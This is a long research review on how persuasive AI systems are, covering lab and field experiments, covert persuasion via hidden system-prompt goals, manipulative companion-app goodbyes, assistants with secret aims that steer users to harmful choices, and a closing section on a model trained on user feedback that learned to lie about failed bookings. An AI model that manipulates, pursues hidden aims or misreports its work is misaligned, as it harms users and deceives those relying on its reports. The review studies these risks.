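| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |
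| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while its other leads combine results from several. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive than before, which could be chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

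Speed and volume explain much of this. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. The researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

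The chat rules also favoured the AI somewhat, because nobody could paste in text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would have closed part of the gap. The experiments tested only text conversations between strangers, whereas a canvasser can use tone of voice and eye contact, and a friend can draw on years of trust.

AI may be more persuasive when people know they are talking to one. In the studies in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had said that an AI's position was more or less fixed, so participants in the main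 studies may have seen no point in defending their own. The topics were trivial, and people may defend their views on immigration more strongly. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal quarrels, the AI or human label made no significant difference.

Voters are usually harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because they have firmer opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Tadepalli describes these effects as several times larger than those of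 typical political advertisements, but Chen and colleagues point out that the advertisement figures came from earlier studies with different participants.

They therefore tested videos and AI chats in one experiment, with 12,988 people in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chats raised it by 20.3. In the minimum wage test, a survey fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study instead. The chats again had a larger effect, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the video.

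Claude persuaded best and Grok worst, but even Grok did better than the video. These results are shares of people who changed sides, so they can't be compared directly with the shifts on 100-point scales above. The AI also had the advantage of more time, since a typical chat lasted seven turns and a video lasted a minute at most. A campaign that pays for people's attention might prefer to show them several videos.

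### Petitions and donations

Changing a rating takes no effort, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each response to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organisation and clicked the button.

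In the first experiment, talking to a model about a petition for seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with talking about something neutral. In the second, which used new strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. The conversations had less effect on donations and on a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation behind the petition, which took more work than signing. People in the first experiment gave the organisation 8 pence more and clicked slightly more often, though the effect on clicking was no longer reliable when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

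The information prompt changed people's opinion of the petition more than most strategies did, but it was the worst of eight at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and starting with small requests before larger ones added 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques did best, adding 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy produced many signatures, so the choice of strategy matters less than whether the conversation happens at all.

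Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found no correlation between how far a condition changed attitudes and how far it raised signing (0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second). This is weak evidence, because results from 15 conditions are compatible with any true correlation from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and results from eight with an even wider range. A more informative finding of theirs is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who already did. A conversation can therefore get a sympathetic person to do something they would otherwise have put off, without changing their mind.

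Facts may still help when they concern what the action will achieve. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would do, competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but people had received it only minutes earlier, and asking for a monthly direct debit would be a more demanding test.

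### How long the effects last

In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

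The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have remained if it had kept losing 60% of what was left each month. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and the remaining effect is small, so a second measurement would be useful.

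The follow-up also suggests that participants were not only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, because someone who changed their rating out of politeness would have little reason to repeat the new answer ten months later. But the effect faded, so a single conversation in spring may matter little in an autumn election. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week, or hold many of them. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated arguments on one issue increase the effect or people tire of them.

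### Paid participants

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research by the Institute, a government body, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 people. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Members of the Institute co-wrote all three studies led by Hackenburg, so the review summarizes much of the same evidence and does not independently support it. Chen, Kalla and Le, who are not part of that group, found broadly similar results.

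All these studies share a weakness, which is that researchers paid people to have the conversations. As Velez and colleagues put it, such experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is taking place. The effect on a whole population also depends on how often that happens:

average effect = share of people who have the conversation × average effect on those people

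Suppose 2% of a country's voters discuss a tax with an AI that argues for it, and they move 10 points on average. The average across all voters then moves 0.2 points. Doubling either the AI's persuasiveness or the share of voters it reaches would raise this to 0.4. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot could raise the issue only when people's everyday conversations offered a suitable opening, and the effect was far smaller than in a conversation devoted to the issue.

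Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so payment alone doesn't explain why they kept talking. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, and people who would never do that may also be harder to persuade.

Tadepalli goes further, arguing that if AI persuaded people in the world as well as it does in experiments, the effects should already be visible, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but an effect of 0.2 points would be too small to detect in an election result, and campaigns rarely leave a random group of voters alone for comparison. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts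 that the results carry over, and thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. This is partly because persuasion, broadly defined, includes building relationships and directing attention, which a ten-minute chat about policy hardly tests.

Random assignment still makes the experiments good evidence about what happens once a conversation has begun. Participants in every condition receive similar payment, so the comparisons between models, prompts and training methods are more trustworthy than the size of any single effect. An experiment with paid participants could detect that one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another and less accurate, which ordinary users had no way to discover.

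The results apply most directly to people who raise an issue themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Someone who asks an assistant whether a proposed tax would work has started much the same conversation as the study's paid participants. Whether the assistant then argues for one side depends on its training and its system prompt.

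## Hidden persuasion during ordinary use

A company could slant its assistant's political answers by adding a few sentences to the system prompt. Something like this happened on 14 May 2025 to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up an unfounded claim about a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked about other subjects. In one case, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

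xAI's explanation was that somebody had altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without permission, so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got round the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) notes, and has since published its system prompts. If the explanation is true, one person with access can do what many people fear from a whole company.

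The attempt was clumsy. The remarks stood out because they had nothing to do with the questions, and when a user asked about them, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reports. Anyone who wanted to avoid attention would wait for a suitable moment and write less. Velez and colleagues tested this approach in the summer of 2026.

### An assistant with a private instruction

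The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a phone version, so people could use it in place of a commercial one. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of the information it had about them. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking political claims. By the time the persuasion began, participants were fairly familiar with the assistant, and their average trust in it had risen from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

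On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups. The control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. The covert group of 1,422 had the same assistant with an extra paragraph in its system prompt, under the heading "Private confidential goals". The overt group of 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one persuasive conversation with a chatbot as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

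The private instruction concerned universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. The researchers expected views on UBI to be easy to shift, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it connects naturally to everyday talk about work and money. They also thought an AI company might want to promote it. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

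The assistant argued against each person's existing view of UBI, giving supporters reasons to oppose it and opponents reasons to support it. The few people with no view got one side at random. The model's instructions were to watch for conversations that touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or poverty, then explain UBI and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if no opening arose. A second model checked the additions and cut closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might have received ordinary advice and then a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make such periods easier to survive.

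### Eight weeks against one conversation

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table gives the changes towards the side the assistant argued for, with 95% intervals in brackets, and compares how people perceived the two kinds of persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
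| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Rise in agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in agreement that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The vote is hypothetical. Velez and colleagues counted support for the payment as a yes and everything else, including neutral answers, as a no.

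The covert shift only just passed the preregistered test, which looked only for movement in the intended direction. The interval starts at zero, so the experiment can't firmly rule out that the eight weeks had no effect. It provides much stronger evidence about the upper limit, since an effect well above 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation, would be hard to reconcile with the data. The researchers also asked one UBI question in each of seven weekly surveys. They found no reliable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

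The result can't be due to the models being unable to persuade. Most conversations used DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about universal basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### How rarely the argument reached anyone

The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and put buttons on its home screen that suggested economic and financial topics. All three groups got these features, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The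 researchers estimate that reaching 60% without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

Part of the difficulty was that people mostly talked about other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other issues would have given the assistant even fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Even when the user wrote something that could have led to UBI, the assistant raised the subject only 11% of the time, as one would expect from an instruction that put discretion first.

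The effect also depended on which side the assistant argued. It slipped in arguments for universal basic income (UBI) more easily than arguments against it, which often began by conceding UBI's benefits. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 away.

Political campaigns must first get people to talk to their chatbot, whereas an assistant's provider already has its users' attention and lacks only a suitable opening. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting attention the harder part of persuasion. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, so persuasion remains expensive even when the arguments are very cheap. Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections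 found that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

If people had simply seen too little of the argument, those who did see it should have moved about as far as those who had the overt conversation. This can be checked with a short calculation. Among people who answered the final survey, the private instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% figure is higher mainly because it includes mentions that took no clear side.) Had each of these people moved by 0.36 SD and everyone else stayed put, the average shift would have been:

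0.51 × 0.36 SD = 0.18 SD

The observed average was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that. Dividing instead of multiplying gives the effect on the people whom the argument reached:

effect on people reached = average effect / rise in the share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.136), calculated from unrounded figures. The overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert instruction. Rarity accounts for a factor of about two, so something else must account for the remaining factor of about five.

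The division assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If the vaguer mentions also moved people a little, each argument had an even smaller effect, and rarity would explain even less.

The effect of a covert remark probably fades, which would explain some of the remaining gap. People answered the questions minutes after the overt conversation, but a covert remark might have come six weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, the same division gave 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Widening the window to a week lowered the estimate to 0.087 SD. People chose when to talk about money, so those who did so just before the survey may differ from the rest, but this pattern would be expected if people soon forget a passing remark.

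The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chats. That left little room for checkable claims, which were associated with greater persuasion in the overt experiments.

More frequent remarks might have persuaded people more, though the evidence is thin. The researchers used each person's first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening for such remarks. The third of participants with the highest predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were not persuaded any more. However, the interval around this result is wide enough to include a doubling of the effect among people one standard deviation above the average in predicted openings.

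### What users noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely than the control group to agree that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (0.120 SD). The first difference is 0.13 points on the five-point scale. That could mean about one person in eight moved up a full point while the others noticed nothing, or that many people had a faint suspicion. The survey had no question about what they thought the assistant was promoting, so it can't show how many realized it was UBI.

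Trust in the assistant did not change measurably (0.026 SD, 95% interval −0.035 to 0.087), but people in the covert group were less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, both by 0.113 SD. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. The finding is tentative because the researchers added these questions late in the study, and the four differences are only just statistically significant after a correction for testing several questions. The covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else, but participants were paid to keep talking, so this is weak reassurance for a company.

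Arguing harder would probably make the commercial problem worse. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI, generated a second reply to each under the overt instruction, and used a reward model to predict how much users would like each reply. The original, covert reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs. When the overt reply did not mention UBI, the two scored about the same, so the open advocacy seems to have lowered the score.

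### Slanted answers to users' own questions

When a user asks about a subject, the assistant doesn't have to look for an opening to bring it up. Velez and colleagues tried this with social media before the UBI experiment began. For nine days in July, half of the 4,423 participants had an assistant that argued, whenever social media came up, that it is good for mental health. The other half had one that gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their assistant.

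The slanted version hid its aim more than the word "argued" suggests. It was instructed not to volunteer any harms, to phrase web searches to find evidence of benefits, and to cite sources that supported its side. This resembles the earlier heat-pump example of one-sided evidence. The instructions made an exception for users in distress, who were to get ordinary help.

Opinions moved 0.168 SD towards the favourable view (95% interval 0.095 to 0.240), about five times the covert effect on UBI. Three weeks later, long after the instruction had been removed, the difference was still 0.101 SD. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after nine weeks. Most of the change was in two beliefs, that heavy use harms young people and that scientists agree social media is harmful. People barely changed their minds about banning children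 under 16 from social media. An assistant that selects its evidence may therefore change people's factual beliefs without changing which policies they support.

The test was not preregistered. The researchers also chose the subject and paid people to raise it, so the test falls between an overt persuasion experiment and ordinary use. Still, it suggests that the effect for UBI was weak because the remarks were inserted into conversations about other subjects, and that persuasion with a hidden aim is not necessarily weak.

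### How often people bring up politics

The risk from slanted answers depends on how often people ask political questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude over one week, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates to 21–27 September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations. EconoTimes notes that the 0.01% figure is the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval.

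Other counts are similarly low. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found, using Anthropic's data for April and May, that about half a percent of American conversations were mainly about politics or public records, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. A keyword search found that 0.74% of conversations with the assistant built by Velez and colleagues were about the midterms during the eight weeks. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to be hard to persuade.

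But political use rises above these averages around elections, when it matters most. Free Systems estimates that a state primary raised the share of political conversations in that state by about 20%. The general election had a far larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in late September.

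Most of these users wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But in judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters often know little about these contests, and Velez and colleagues chose UBI because people without settled opinions should be easier to persuade. A slanted answer about an obscure ballot measure would reach someone who had asked for help hours before voting, so its effect would have little time to fade.

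### What a determined company could do differently

Velez and colleagues made covert persuasion easier in some ways than it would be in practice. They picked a favourable issue, paid for ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Participants would have held firmer opinions on abortion or a presidential election. A company could try to push users left or right on every issue at once, but this would give outsiders who compared its assistant's answers over time more chances to notice.

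In other ways, the experiment probably understates what a company could achieve. It relied only on a deliberately restrained instruction in the system prompt, whereas post-training for persuasion has made models more persuasive in other experiments. The assistant did not draw on slanted sources about UBI. Participants used it for a month, while some people have relied on the same commercial assistant for years. They had also agreed to take part in a study and knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the covert shift lasted.

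Even an effect of this size could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, if a widely used assistant produced it across a whole electorate. A shift of 1 percentage point is worth little to a campaign that pays for every conversation, but a provider could produce it by editing a prompt, at almost no extra cost. The main downside for the provider would be the risk of being caught.

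The assistant in the experiment mostly had to wait for users to mention money or work, but a personal agent can send the first message. The closest evidence on what this would change comes from the digest story and the suggested topics, which almost doubled the share of people reached within three weeks. An agent that sends a morning news summary could raise an issue with its user every day. It would not need to argue for anything in the summary if it could slant its answer to the user's follow-up question.

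## Emotional pressure and hidden aims in conversation

The test cases above include an invented example of a companion app's sulky message to a user who is leaving, but popular apps send very similar replies. Companion apps offer a character to talk to as a friend or partner, and many make more money the longer people stay. Unlike the assistant that slipped in remarks about basic income, which relied on arguments, these apps often appeal to guilt or curiosity.

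### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues examined goodbyes because a goodbye clearly signals that the user wants to stop. Between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). After long conversations on some apps, more than half did.

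That count was a preliminary step in the study, which De Freitas (2026) summarises in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The researchers then audited six apps on the market, some with millions of users. They held 200 short conversations on each, using new accounts, fresh chats or different characters so that an app's memory of one conversation would not affect the next. After four exchanges they sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. Two people sorted the 1,200 replies independently and agreed almost every time.

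PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative in 59% of cases, followed by Talkie's (57%), Replika's (31%), Character.ai's (26.5%) and Chai's (13.5%). Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. The study's overall figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. An earlier version of the paper reported 43%, which is also the result when both Flourish and Chai are excluded (347 of 800), so the two versions may have averaged different apps. None of these averages accounts for how many people use each app, and the differences between apps are more informative.

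The audit can't show why the apps reply this way. A developer may have asked for clingy replies in the system prompt, training may have rewarded them, or the model may be imitating possessive lovers from fiction. Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

### Why people stay

In the first of several preregistered experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then sent a prewritten goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either a neutral reply from Jessie or one that used one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, described below.

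| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
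| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

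All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The most widely quoted result, that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. They sent an average of 3.60, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply, a rise of more than 14 times the neutral average. That is about three more messages of roughly five words each, and people stayed 82 seconds longer.

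Part of this may be ordinary turn-taking. Announcing that you have one more thing to say practically obliges the other person to ask what it is, whereas "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. Testing a third reply, such as a friendly question about the user's evening plans, would have helped separate the two explanations.

Participants also rated how angry, guilty, curious and entertained they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages under every tactic, but not for the extra time. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies because people gave the ratings after the chat and the researchers did not vary the feelings directly.

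Much of the added engagement consisted of people saying goodbye again. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after saying goodbye, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that farewell tactics will work better on more attached users, but nobody has tested this. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after five minutes and 15 minutes. This shows the line can work without a relationship, but 15 minutes is too short to show what a relationship would add. In *The AI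 Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), one user describes an app that appealed to "the love that we shared" when people tried to delete their accounts. The user believed the company was counting on upset children to change their minds.

### Anger and distrust afterwards

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and said how they would react. The neglect and restraint lines made them much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The fear-of-missing-out line had none of these effects, although it had kept people in the conversation longest.

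De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. The experiment supports a milder claim, since participants rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They noticed some manipulation but did not mind it enough to leave. De Freitas also reports that people who suspect manipulation are less likely to continue the conversation out of curiosity.

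### Assistants with a hidden aim

Users can easily notice when an assistant pressures them to stay as they say goodbye, but they usually can't see the aim behind a product recommendation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant tries to steer users toward bad choices.

Each of the 233 participants read requests from an imaginary user and rated four options for each request. In the financial half of the study, the user wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a place to buy clothes online. One option suited the request. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low starting price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. In the emotional half, the user had low self-esteem, had quarrelled with a friend or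 had faced criticism at work. The best option was to tackle the problem, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

Participants then discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version tried to help. A second had a secret target. Its prompt awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same target plus a list of manipulative tactics from psychology. All three had the participant's answers to a personality test.

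| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral version. The hidden aim raised harmful switches by 27 to 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are used. The neutral version's rate also shows that some people move to a bad option without anyone pushing them.

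The list of tactics made no significant difference to these switches. With only about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 points, so this doesn't show that the tactics are useless. The tactics may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial group with tactics, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% when the agent had only the hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 10% and 8%. Most people in every group still called the agent helpful.

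Even the version with the list rarely bullied users. In financial replies, it tried to make the user feel good 30% of the time and used guilt 2% of the time. In emotional replies, the figures were 46% and 5%. Users watching for threats and sulking would therefore have missed most of its attempts to influence them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study from Google DeepMind, reached a similar result about tactics. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive.

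In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one such cue, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no reliable difference between them. The same was true when people switched between funds or staked what they believed was a real bonus on their investment. But the version told to manipulate was better than the other at strengthening an existing preference for a fund, and only that version beat the cards at reversing people's choice of supplement.

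Health was also where Gemini influenced people least. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, and these reviews were unusually persuasive, so the model had less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

People tended to change their minds less often when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear. The appeals may have put people off, or Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so their data can't separate these explanations.

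The results show that a company would need little expertise to steer its customers, since a sentence or two telling the assistant its goal achieved most of the effect. They also fit the earlier finding that an instruction has far more influence when the conversation is about the decision itself than when the assistant must wait for a chance to bring it up. Neither experiment shows that concealment made the aim effective, because neither included an assistant that announced its goal. Models also persuade well when they argue openly.

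### A gloomy fundraiser

An agent's general manner might influence people even if the agent uses no particular tactic. In Genç, Niforatos and colleagues' *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked for three minutes to an agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

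The agent's personality clearly changed how people felt. People who talked with a pessimistic agent were in a worse mood, felt less in control, and thought the agent less competent and trustworthy. Differences between the eight agents accounted for about 18% of the variation in how pleasant people felt, but only about 4% of the variation in donations. If personality had no effect on donations, chance would produce differences at least that large about 7% of the time.

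Pessimistic agents collected slightly more in donations than optimistic ones, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and attitude accounted for about 1% of the variation. Genç and colleagues nevertheless warn that gloomy language could exploit people by making them feel bad enough to comply. Their data give little support to this mechanism, because people in a better mood gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. If pessimism raised donations at all, it probably did so in some other way, perhaps by making the animals' situation seem more urgent.

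People who trusted the agent more also donated more, by nearly €1 per point of trust. But they rated the agent after deciding how much to donate, so donating may have led them to trust it more. The experiment was also a poor test of authority. In a separate check, 193 people correctly identified the agent's attitude 89% of the time, but could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time.

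### How training can produce manipulation nobody specified

Researchers gave instructions to the agents with hidden aims. Training can produce similar behaviour without such instructions if it rewards something that manipulation happens to increase.

Suppose an assistant that books flights fails to make a booking. Sometimes it admits the error, and the annoyed user clicks a thumbs-down. Occasionally it writes that the flight is booked, and the user, who can't see the failed attempt, clicks a thumbs-up. The training program has no record of the users' reasons, so it makes false confirmations more likely. The next version of the model produces more of them, and they earn more approval. Although the developer only wanted satisfied customers, after several rounds the assistant lies routinely.

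Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this in an experiment with a small Llama model. Other language models played the users and supplied the approval. The Llama model began with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it lied about bookings. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted it to.

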